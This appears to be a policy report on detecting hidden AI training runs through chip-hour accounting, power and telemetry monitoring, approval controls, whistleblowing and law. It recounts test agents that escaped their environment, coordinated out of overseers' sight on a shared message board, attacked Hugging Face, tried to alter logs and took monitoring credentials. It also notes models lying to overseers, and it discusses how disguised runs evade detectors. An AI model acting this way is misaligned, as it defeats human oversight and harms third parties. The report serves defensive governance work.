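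The bill averaged about US$1.5 billion a month. An accountant might consider an unexplained remainder of 3 per cent trivial, but it would be worth about US$45 million a month. That is enough to pay for a large model, since it exceeds the highest of the earlier estimates for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. There is no evidence that Anthropic's remainder is 3 per cent, or that Anthropic calculates one.

Even a published total can leave out some chips. Denain and Wu note that the research computing bill in Z.ai's prospectus covers services from other companies but not hardware that Z.ai owns. MiniMax, by contrast, rented all of its research computing. OpenAI owned few AI chips in 2024, so Epoch AI could treat its cloud spending that year as its entire computing supply. A developer that rents everything can draw up its balance most easily, because its suppliers' bills give the full total. For later years,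 Epoch AI had to estimate the size of OpenAI's fleet from the total power capacity the company disclosed. That figure limits how much computing the chips could have done but doesn't show how they were used.

Estimates of how spending divides between experiments and final training runs are also too rough to reveal a hidden run. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs account for about 10 to 23 per cent of research computing spending, but some of the underlying figures are very uncertain. For example, they estimate that MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 probably cost between US$5 million and US$51 million to train. If outsiders cannot estimate the cost of a released model more precisely, they have little hope of spotting an unreleased one in the spending figures.

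These disclosures give totals and broad purposes, but they don't state how many chip-hours are unexplained or give the results of any check on the job logs, so none of them is a chip-hour balance. Developers may well keep such figures internally, as Nvidia did for its research clusters.

Regulators depend on the same internal records. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the larger run in the example. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on compute figures reported by developers, and that none had an independent technical way to check whether a developer had disclosed every relevant run. A developer that did not know about an unsanctioned run would leave it out of its report.

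## Whether power and chip measurements would show the run

The chip-hour balance depends on what people enter in the scheduler, so it cannot expose a training run logged as inference. Power meters and sensors provide a second record, because chips draw power in a different pattern when training a model than when answering users' questions.

### Why power rises and falls during training

In a large training run, each chip works on its own share of a batch of data. The chips then exchange their results and all apply the same correction to the model, so none can start the next batch until the slowest has finished. They draw more power while calculating than while exchanging results. Because thousands of chips do this at the same time, the cluster's power draw rises and falls, typically about once a second.

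Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modelled this cycle from published measurements. In their model, the high-power phase takes up 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle, and power drops by about 30 per cent for the rest. *EasyRider* (2026) describes much larger swings, with big clusters shedding 80 to 95 per cent of their load in a fraction of a second, every few seconds. For the invented run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which draws 13.5 megawatts at its peak, these figures imply a swing of roughly 4 to 13 megawatts.

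Inference has no such shared rhythm because requests arrive at irregular times and vary in length. Different groups of chips are therefore busy at different moments, and the fluctuations in their power use partly cancel out.

Electricity companies have already recorded rhythms of this kind from outside. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that a year of grid measurements by Dominion, a Virginia utility, contained a cycle that repeated about every 2.5 seconds. The data centres' workloads caused the cycle, though it first looked like a fault in the grid's stability. Another utility, Southern Company, now limits how much a site's power may swing at such frequencies.

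### A meter for the whole site

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham asked whether one meter on a site's power supply could detect training. They had no recordings from a real site, so they simulated some, using Ko and Zhu's model for training and their own model for inference. In each five-minute recording, one large job made up 90 per cent of the computing load, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs made up the rest. The detector had to classify the large job as training or inference.

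The main difficulty is that the rhythm is not perfectly regular. An overheating chip or a congested network slows every step, perhaps for hours. A simple test for a strong signal at one fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of runs with a steady pace, but only 59 per cent when the pace drifted slightly.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves:

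1. The detector cuts the recording into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
2. For each piece, it measures how strong the power swings are at each frequency.
3. It looks for a path from piece to piece that stays on strong frequencies without jumping far between them. Each jump lowers the path's score.
4. If the best path scores above a threshold, the detector reports training.

A training run produces such a path even when its pace varies, but the irregular swings of inference rarely do. With the threshold set for a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the method detected every run with a steady or moderately uneven pace, and 96 per cent of those with the most uneven pace.

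The meter has to take at least two readings a second, and each reading must average the power over no more than half a second. When the averaging period was a full second, detection fell to about a third. If the rhythm repeats once a second, each one-second reading averages a high phase with a low phase, so all the readings are about the same. A billing meter that records a total every few minutes would be no use.

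Other regular loads can look like training. The researchers simulated five, including user requests that arrive in regular bursts and the cycling of a chip's own power controls. Three more elaborate detectors each classified every one of these loads as training in at least 97 per cent of recordings.

Kimpson and colleagues point out that a large enough energy store between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm, so that the meter records a flat load, though they did not simulate this. A site might install such a store only to protect the grid. A second meter between the store and the chips would still record the rhythm.

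### Readings from the chips

Telemetry from the chips gives more detail. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. They recorded these every second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the other 185 included scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video work and idle chips.

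The researchers calculated 166 figures from each 30-second stretch, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. They used these to build a random forest, a set of several hundred decision trees that vote on the answer. It classified 98.2 per cent of the stretches correctly and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of those without training. It was also over 99 per cent accurate on ordinary jobs on a model of chip that was not in the data used to build it, which matters to a developer that keeps buying new chips.

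The readings contain no code, data or model weights, so a cloud supplier could run the same check without learning the developer's secrets.

### A probe on the power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current about 10 million times a second, rather than relying on the chip's own readings. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. They recorded every model during inference and three kinds of training.

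The detector sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy when tested on models it had not seen. Training stood out mainly because it includes a step, absent from inference, in which the chip updates the model. The chip spends most of that step moving numbers in and out of memory, so the current briefly becomes quieter.

One of the three kinds of training was LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that can take less than four chip-hours, too little to show up in any chip-hour balance. A probe or telemetry on the right chip could therefore detect jobs that compute accounting misses, but this would require a sensor, or at least a stream of readings, for every chip.

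### Results against disguised runs

All three studies also tested training that someone had deliberately disguised as other work.

| Study | Detection of disguised training | Added cost of the disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | as low as 27 per cent of five-minute recordings, but at least 87 per cent of runs within a day | 93 to 267 per cent more computing for the two most effective disguises |
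| Rahman and Tajdari | 43 to 87 per cent for the hardest group, and at least 99.6 per cent for jobs on several chips | not measured |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | at least 99 per cent for three disguises, and 48 to 88 per cent for a fourth, or at least 98 per cent with an extra rule | 28 to 69 per cent of training speed |

The rates in the table are for disguises that the detectors had not met before.

Avoiding the power detector in this way takes extra computing, which makes an employee's run easier to find by accounting for chip-hours. The invented run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs 6.9 million chip-hours. With 93 per cent more computing it would need 13.3 million, and if the run had no entry in the scheduler, the unexplained remainder would rise from 3 per cent of the fleet's chip-hours to about 12 per cent. The 93 per cent figure comes from training a model with only 30 million parameters, and the figure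 for a large model could be quite different.

In April 2026, before any of these studies appeared, Ansari reviewed the evidence and concluded that the robustness of such detectors against deliberate evasion "remains undemonstrated". He also found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Researchers have since tested both, but his caution still applies because none of the three studies used measurements from a cluster with thousands of chips. One was a simulation, one used at most eight chips at a time, and one used a single chip.

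The simulation is hard to check on a small scale. On a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, the training rhythm changed the power draw by only about 0.4 per cent, because the chip had no others to wait for. The large swings come from many chips working together, so only recordings from a real cluster can confirm the result. Dominion's measurements are encouraging because they prove that a rhythm from computing work can reach the grid, but they do not show how often a detector would be right. The model of inference has even less support, because Kimpson and colleagues had no real recordings to compare it with.

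The detectors also did best against disguises that their designers had anticipated. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the original detector missed one type of disguise every time, but after they trained it on examples of that type, it caught every instance. Detection rates were lowest for disguises designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the detector, so a developer has good reason to keep the details of its detector from the staff it monitors.

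The physical measurements all came from Nvidia chips. A developer such as Anthropic, which also uses chips from Google and Amazon, would have to repeat them on those chips.

### Training and approved training

A detector of this kind shows that a chip is training a model, but not whether anyone approved the training, which is what the developer needs to know. Most jobs on a research cluster may be approved training, so an alarm for every training job there would be useless. The detector helps most where no training should be happening.

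One such place is a group of chips that the records list as idle or broken (form A). The developer may not need a sophisticated detector there. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that an idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, while the A100 in its training tests drew about 370. If an administrator has marked 960 chips as broken but they are drawing 1.35 megawatts, somebody is using them.

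An unauthorised run could also be hidden in the part of the fleet that serves users, which at OpenAI was around half. If the scheduler lists a job as inference but its power readings look like training, the two records disagree and somebody has to explain why (form B).

Power readings are much less useful when a run has an approved training project behind it but differs from the approval (form C), because the log and the meter both correctly indicate training. The developer could still notice that the rhythm continued after the project's end date or came from more chips than the project was allowed. A lasting change of pace might also mean that the team had switched to a different model, since the length of each step depends partly on model size and batch size, but engineers change these settings for good reasons too. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* found that total electricity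 use sets only a loose limit on hidden work, so it cannot establish how much computing took place.

If the wrong person approved the run (form D), the measurements will match the records exactly.

### Comparing a chip with its declared work

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, came closer to the question the developer needs to answer. His detector learns the pattern of a chip's current during the work its operator has declared, and raises an alarm when the current departs from that pattern. The detector needs no examples of forbidden training or of attempts to disguise it.

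He tested it on one H200 running a small language model. The declared work was inference and idle time. On the test day, he hid 188 periods of training within the inference, each lasting five seconds to four minutes. The detector caught all of them, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That false-alarm figure is less reassuring than it sounds because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of the 8.8 hours. There were no false alarms during the half-hour of inference, but a test that short cannot rule out a true rate of up to about six an hour.

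The method would suit a cluster that serves a few known models, because the developer could record each model's measurements in advance. It would work badly on a research cluster, where each new experiment would look unfamiliar and the detector would raise an alarm whether or not the experiment was approved. It would also raise alarms for work unrelated to AI.

The detector needs recordings that cover every kind of declared work and contain no training. When one kind of declared work was missing, the detector raised constant alarms, so anyone using it would have noticed. When the recordings contained some training, it could fail to raise an alarm for hidden training. Kimpson therefore recommends that someone witness the recordings being made, and that the monitor's owners regularly run some training to check that the alarm goes off.

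### False alarms across a fleet

Interpreting a false-alarm rate requires knowing what it is a rate of. Suppose that five of the invented developer's ten clusters, with 100,000 chips in all, serve users and should do no training. Suppose also that each cluster is a separate site with its own meter, and that the published rates hold there. The next table shows how many false alarms the developer would get on a day with no hidden training.

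| Method | What the rate covers | Published rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site meter, each recording separately | five minutes at one site | 1 per cent | 14 |
| Site meter, evidence added up | one day at one site | about 0.1 per cent | 0.005, or about two a year |
| Chip telemetry | 30 seconds on one chip | 3.06 per cent | 8.8 million |
| Comparison with declared work | continuous monitoring of one chip | one alarm in 8.8 hours | 273,000 |

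The telemetry detector makes 2,880 decisions a day about each chip, or 288 million across the five clusters. Nobody could investigate 3 per cent of those, which is about 8.6 million a day. Gargiulo and Kulp's 97 per cent accuracy does not belong in the table because it reflects mistakes of every kind, including training that the detector mistook for something else.

The two rows for the site meter differ because of how Kimpson and colleagues combined the recordings. Their detector scores each recording by how unusual it would be without a large training run. The score is 5 if only one in 100 recordings made without such a run would look at least as suspicious, and about 0.7 if half would. The detector multiplies the scores together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five recordings in a row with a score of 5 give 3,125, so detecting a clear case takes 25 minutes. A single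 odd recording has little effect, because the ordinary ones that follow soon bring the product back down.

In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this method gave three false alarms. But it assumes that innocent recordings look suspicious at random, and real mistakes tend to occur together. An inference service with a regular cycle might look suspicious in every recording all day, until the product passed 1,000. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of known harmless rhythms for each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. Someone outside the cluster's team would need to own the list, since anything on it no longer raises an alarm.

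A developer could also count the suspicious recordings at each site. An ordinary inference cluster would produce about three a day out of 288. An undisguised training run that took over most of the cluster would produce at least 276. The most effective disguise in the simulation would reduce that to about 78 on average, although some disguised runs produced hardly more than an ordinary cluster.

If 960 chips are training together, the telemetry detector should flag nearly all of them in nearly every 30-second stretch, whereas on average it flags 3 per cent of chips doing other work. The developer could therefore investigate only jobs in which most of the chips look suspicious for an hour. This would filter out scattered false alarms, but it would still flag an approved inference job that looks like training on every chip it uses. The published 3 per cent average doesn't show how common such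 jobs are, so a developer would have to run the detector on its own approved work for some weeks before relying on it.

### Who reads the meter

Sumitomo's brokers kept records that Hamanaka could not edit. Whether an employee could edit chip measurements depends on how much of the machine's software they control. Rahman and Tajdari considered two kinds of evader: a cloud customer, who controls only their own programs, and an operator, who controls all the software on the machine. Most researchers at a developer probably have only a customer's control and cannot change the measurements. A cluster administrator may have an operator's control, and the study's results hold only if nobody can alter the measurements.

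A separate meter avoids this problem. On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's own power readings with those of a smart plug at the wall. During ordinary AI and scientific jobs, the plug recorded 68 to 80 watts more than the chip reported, because it also measured the power used by the rest of the computer. During some disguised jobs, the gap grew to between 180 and 230 watts, because the disguise created extra work for the computer's main processor, which the chip's readings did not cover.

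The closest equivalent to a broker's own statement is a power meter that is read by facilities staff, a landlord or an electricity company, and that the cluster's users and administrators cannot alter. The readings also have to go straight to whoever checks them, unlike the bank statements that Daiwa let Iguchi receive.

Large sites already measure power at several levels. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 chips. Main switchboards of about 3 megawatts feed smaller panels, each rated for up to 197.5 kilowatts, and these panels supply the racks. Readings from the racks' power supplies were consistently too high, so the engineers used the panels' sensors to correct them. They did this to fit more computing into a fixed supply of power, but a developer could use the same sensors to check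 its job records.

Panel readings could also help detect smaller runs. The invented run on 960 chips would account for less than 5 per cent of the load in a cluster of 20,000, far below the 90 per cent share in the simulation. But its 1.35 megawatts would take up the full capacity of about seven such panels, where it would be nearly the only load. The sensors would have to take two readings a second, and someone would first have to test the detector on real panels.

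When a developer rents its chips, the supplier can take the measurements. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that suppliers could probably still detect a run split across several of them if each could classify its own jobs and they shared their records.

An outside meter, like a broker's statement, shows amounts but not the reasons for them. Cheerla and Yogarathnam note that measurements at the grid connection cannot always distinguish a drop in computing work from a switch to backup power.

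## Who would have to notice and act

A meter may record 13.5 megawatts going into chips that the scheduler lists as idle, but an unauthorised training run on those chips will continue until someone reads the figure, asks what the chips are doing and stops the run. That person must not depend on whoever started it. Sumitomo's brokers kept records of Hamanaka's trades for about ten years, but their paperwork usually went to Hamanaka himself.

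### OpenAI's alarms in the summer of 2026

The best public evidence of how quickly a developer acts on its own alarms comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, AI agents that the company was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI had approved the tests, so this was not an unauthorised training run, but its staff also had to decide whether something odd inside an approved job was serious enough to stop it.

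The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The "message board" was a shared software store where the agents had begun leaving each other notes, a use OpenAI had not intended.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The tests continue |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm | On-call staff trace it to a test and advise that the test need not stop |
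| 4–5 July | The software store fails, and a second alarm follows | OpenAI repairs the store and resumes the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A third alarm | Staff begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20–21 July | Evidence connects OpenAI's agents to the break-in | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, then the public |

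About 54 days passed between the first sighting and the decision to stop, while the hypothetical training run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 9,600 chips would have taken only 30 days.

The staff who answered the alarm on 27 June knew about the message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the second alarm eight days later did not know that the board existed or how significant it was. Sumitomo had a similar problem in the early 1990s, when its investigators found poor control over the copper team but the company did not fix it.

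OpenAI also had a better detector than the ones that raised these alarms. This detector used AI to read the written reasoning of many of OpenAI's models for signs of misconduct, but OpenAI did not use it during these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the detector's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the detector using what it learned from the incident.

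The clean-up matters more for hidden training runs. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using the research model mainly responsible, or its close relatives, was shut down. On 29 July, OpenAI found another saved version from the same family still in use and shut that down too. People may have missed it because it had little traffic. Even so, OpenAI needed six more days to find everything it was running from one family of models, during its most urgent investigation.

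On 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under a rule OpenAI has since introduced, staff on call are expected to pause the job after a severe alarm unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building a system that would stop a test automatically if nobody answers the alarm.

The same rule would suit an unexplained training job. Pausing 9,600 chips for four hours wastes 38,400 chip-hours, which would cost about US$77,000 at US$2 per chip-hour. The team can then restart from its last checkpoint. Ten such false alarms a year would cost about US$770,000, far less than one hidden run on 9,600 chips.

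### Who approves a run and who keeps the log

Segregation of duties, the first of the five checks that Sumitomo lacked, would give different people the jobs of requesting chips, approving the request, running the scheduler and checking the totals. Limits on size, the fourth check, determine how senior the approver has to be. The invented developer with 200,000 chips could use a scheme like this:

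| Job | Chip-hours | Who approves it | Who else reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a weak model | 1,700 | the project's manager | compute accountants, in a random sample |
| Fine-tuning the best unreleased model | 1,700 | the manager and the keeper of that model's files | compute accountants, every time |
| A run of 10²⁴ FLOP | 690,000 | the committee that divides chips among teams | compute accountants, every time |
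| A run of 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 million | the chief executive | compute accountants and a committee of the board |

The compute accountants, who draw up the chip-hour balance, should report to the finance department, because a research director who is short of chips has a reason to accept a convenient explanation.

The committee would have a manageable number of requests. Approved work takes up 115.2 million chip-hours in a normal month. If half of that serves users, research has 57.6 million, enough for at most 83 jobs of 690,000 chip-hours, or about four each working day. The real number would be lower because smaller jobs also need chips.

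The developer needs a separate safeguard against the scheduler's administrators, who may be able to start a job and then edit the log. The simplest is to copy each entry, as the scheduler writes it, to a system that another department runs. If an administrator then changed the original, it would no longer match the copy.

The OpenAI incident offers some support for keeping a separate copy. Some of the agents tried to erase or alter records of their own work, but OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs its monitors read. But agents also obtained credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool, and a log is independent only if the people and programs it covers cannot get into the system that holds it.

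### Senior researchers and successful teams

Compulsory leave, part of the fifth check, is much less effective against a training run than against a long-running position like Hamanaka's. If a researcher takes two weeks' leave at a random time each year and secretly trains a model for 30 days, also at a random time, the chance that the two overlap is about 12 per cent. A researcher who chooses the dates can avoid any overlap.

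Random reviews are better suited to short jobs. If reviewers examine a tenth of all large jobs each week, the chance that they pick a given four-week run at least once is about 34 per cent. If they examine a quarter, it is 68 per cent. If the run took 13 weeks instead, the chances would be 75 and 98 per cent. These figures assume that the reviewer can recognise the run as unapproved, so the reviewer must know the research but work on another team.

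Reviewers also have to check the people nobody wants to bother. Sumitomo treated Hamanaka's reported profits as a reason to trust him. The equivalent at a developer is a team that keeps producing better results than its chip budget should allow. Suppose a team with 100,000 approved chip-hours presents a model that would normally take 690,000 to train. The team may have found a much more efficient method, which the company will want to know about, or it may have used chips that it did not report. Reviewers would learn which by asking how the team trained the model.

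### Who hears a colleague's concern

A colleague may notice an unapproved run before an accountant does, because the queue is unusually long or because they are asked to repair a job that no one has mentioned in meetings. What happens next depends on who receives the complaint. When Threlkeld sent his documents to the LME in 1991, Hamanaka himself went to London to explain them.

Two OpenAI employees emailed executives months before the Hugging Face incident to warn that staff were not properly monitoring tests of the newest models. According to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story republished by Business Standard, the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

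Employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security made most everyday security decisions, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same story. A spokesman replied that OpenAI takes every report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) traced such complaints back to before ChatGPT launched in late 2022.

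The employees are anonymous and may be overstating their warnings. But OpenAI later partly agreed with them, writing that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", although its technical report, published the same day, used the milder "could have".

A channel for complaints is not enough if the complaints go to the people responsible for the release date. Anthropic set up an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its safety policy. Reports go first to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of that policy, but an employee who distrusts the officer can go to the board. Reports of an unapproved run need a similar second route, because the first person to receive them may be the one who allowed the run.

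### What developers have promised

The most relevant commitment is the "eyes on everything" project in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. By 1 January 2027, the company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. If the records covered every large job, they would provide most of what a chip-hour balance requires. Anthropic presumably does not have such records yet, since it lists them as a goal.

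The rules on using new models internally are looser. Anthropic wrote in *Previous goals* (2026), its archive of completed or dropped goals, that the Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal use of a new model before its safety audit is complete. The team then had to finish the audit and seek approval again. Anthropic retired that goal in October 2026 and said it would publish more about its thinking later.

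OpenAI's promises mostly concern incidents. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires AI monitoring of the reasoning in all reinforcement learning and all tests that involve tools. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These rules could help after an alarm has gone off, but they do not cover who may start a run.

The September 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework extended the company's safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. These reviews start with a model the company already knows it has. None of the three companies has published a rule on who must approve a training run of a given size, though all of them must have some way of allocating their chips.

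Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic removes parts of its roadmap before publication to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers. Its directors and all full-time employees see the full version, so thousands of people could notice a broken promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, objected that the company "can change the contents at any time", which leaves the public relying on trust.

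OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face incident, and they published their own account of how the models behaved. Jackson and Ford (2026) drew on that account in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* to report that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI described the subject of the groups' investigation as "model alignment issues", which would not necessarily include how its staff handled the alarms. Jackson and Ford called the investigation's limits "terrifying".

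OpenAI explained little about why its staff let the test continue on 27 June. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company's report contained essentially none of its employees' reasoning.

### AI agents as insiders

Companies and governments run insider-risk programmes to detect staff who misuse their access. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that these programmes should cover AI models too. They wrote for US government agencies and contractors, but their argument also applies to developers.

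American agencies define an insider by authorised access and harmful actions, whether or not the insider intends harm. AI models now have such access, and in experiments they have taken such actions, including sabotage and lying to their overseers. But most existing rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not apply to a model. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in the settings where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and preparing procedures to withdraw their access.

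They admit that misbehaviour in an artificial experiment does not prove that a model will misbehave when doing real work. The Alibaba agent's cryptocurrency mining and the Hugging Face incident are stronger evidence, because nobody had set out to provoke either.

The claim that AI and human insiders are "functionally indistinguishable" goes too far, at least for detection. A developer can record every command an agent gives and often its written reasoning, while no employer has comparable records of its human staff. After the incident, OpenAI searched millions of these agent records.

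In other respects AI agents are harder to control than people. Segregation of duties assumes that the person who approves a request will judge it independently. If one agent asks for 960 chips and another copy of the same model approves the request, the approval may not be independent, even though the company's log shows two names. During the Hugging Face incident, an agent hesitated because it thought its next step might be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO", which the first took as permission to carry on, and it did.

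That is a small version of a wrongly approved run (form D), because the agent asked for approval and received it from something that had no authority to give it. A developer that lets agents start training jobs should therefore require approval for any job above a modest size from a human, or at least from a system the agents cannot write to.

### Suppliers and financial auditors

Cloud companies and data-centre operators know how many chips a developer uses and how much power those chips draw. But they do not know what the developer has approved, and they have little reason to ask, since they earn money from heavy use. Merrill Lynch was in a similar position with the "B" account. A supplier is most useful if it sends its usage figures straight to the developer's finance department rather than to the engineers who run the cluster.

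Financial auditors can demand to see a company's books, but they look for errors large enough to mislead an investor. They commonly ignore errors below something like half a per cent of revenue. Anthropic reported revenue of US$17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing, so the threshold for that quarter would be US$85 million. The invented run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs US$14 million at US$2 a chip-hour, or 0.08 per cent of the quarter's revenue. Even the highest estimate for the run, US$29 million, is about a third of the threshold.

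A bigger difficulty than size is that an unapproved training run leaves a developer's accounts true, whereas Hamanaka's concealment made Sumitomo's false. The developer rented the chips, paid for them, and recorded the payment as spending on computing. If somebody had logged the run as inference, the company might report US$14 million of research spending as a cost of serving customers, but that would be a trivial error.

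American securities rules nearly cover the problem. Listed companies must maintain controls that would detect unauthorised use of their assets, and reserved chips are arguably assets. But the rule covers only use "that could have a material effect on the financial statements", and an auditor could reasonably conclude that one hidden run would not have such an effect.

A developer could still hire an accounting firm to check its chip-hour balance as a separate task. The firm would need to count chip-hours instead of dollars and choose a much lower threshold. For the invented fleet, a threshold of half a per cent of the month's total would be 720,000 chip-hours, close to the size of the smaller run.

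### What the law requires

No law in force in the European Union, California or New York requires a developer to get permission before a large training run. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on the largest runs to the US government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The closest rule is in the EU's AI Act, which requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model's training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or once the developer knows that it will. The smaller invented run is far below that limit. The Act also mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it might not cover a model that an employee trained in secret.

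OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the safety chapter of the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act. Signatories agree to guard against insider threats to their models, not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns, and to remind staff of their whistleblower policy every year. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower law has also protected people who report breaches of the Act.

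California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The larger hypothetical run, which trains a new model from scratch with 6.9 million chip-hours, uses a tenth of that, so its model would fall below the threshold. The law counts the computing used to train the original model together with any later fine-tuning, so someone who used 1,700 chip-hours to fine-tune a model already above the threshold would produce another model above it.

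SB 53 is also the most specific of these laws on internal use. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks. They must also report certain serious incidents within 15 days, but an unapproved run that has hurt nobody would probably not count.

SB 53's whistleblower section protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A safety researcher who found a hidden run might qualify, but an accountant or a scheduler administrator, who is more likely to find one, might not. Employees who did not qualify would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal acts, but training a model without management's approval is not necessarily illegal.

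Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* proposes narrowing this gap by making it illegal for a developer to lie about following its own safety framework, so that existing whistleblower protections apply. SB 53 now includes such a ban. The ban would help with hidden training only if the developer had promised in its framework to approve every large run properly.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives large developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a serious incident. It has no whistleblower section of its own.

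Three proposals in the US Congress would go further, though none was law in early December 2026. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so it would not affect a model its makers never intended to release. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could at least ask to see the job log. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards.

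Anthropic has published its own proposal for a federal law. The incidents it lists include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. That clause would not cover an employee who mislabelled a training job for the same purpose.

Regulators also tend to act late. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August 2026, about a month after the company announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and disclosed it publicly, but a training run that stays inside the developer's own network has no outside victim to report it.

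### Runs approved from the top

Most of these checks end with a senior manager who can say whether a run is approved. They fail if that manager approved the run without the authority to. The compute accountants will find a job that matches its record, and a colleague who complains will hear that the chief executive knows about it.

The board has to reserve some decisions for itself in advance, such as whether to allow runs above 10²⁶ FLOP or any training that removes a model's safety limits. If the company's rules instead let the chief executive approve any run, every run the chief executive approves is properly approved, however unwise. Sumitomo's finance department had the right to refuse Hamanaka's loans only because the company had put that right in writing.

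The board then needs figures that do not pass through the executives. The board of OpenAI's foundation has a Safety and Security Committee, separate from the internal group that advises OpenAI's leadership. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as amended in April 2026, lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and chooses some of the company's directors.

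Both bodies could receive the chip-hour balance directly from the accountants each month, with a list of the largest jobs and who approved them. Without that, the trust's reviewers would be examining a report the company wrote. If executives left a run out of the report, the reviewers would have to find the run some other way.

SB 53 requires large developers to pass anonymous safety concerns from covered employees to their officers and directors every quarter, except to any officer or director the employee has accused.

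Outside evaluators could be a further check if they worked inside the company all year. Anthropic has committed to embedding some and plans to publish a proposal on their funding and independence by 15 December 2026. Evaluators who see a model only before its release are much less useful for this purpose, because they see only the models that the developer shows them and may have little time to test them. The head of one evaluation company told Axios (*AI's alarming new skill*) that they used to get about five weeks with a model and now sometimes get only five days.

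### The cost to research and privacy

Approvals slow research down, especially when the jobs are short. If a committee takes two days to decide on a month-long run, the project takes about 7 per cent longer, though the scheduler can give the chips to somebody else in the meantime. The same two days would triple the time for a one-day experiment, and a researcher may run dozens of those before finding an idea worth a large run. This is a good reason to let project managers approve small jobs, unless the jobs use the company's strongest models.

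Tighter security is a greater burden than paperwork. Anthropic has built prototypes of its research systems under extreme security to test how much that security would reduce productivity, though its October update gave no figure. In May, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within the next year or two.

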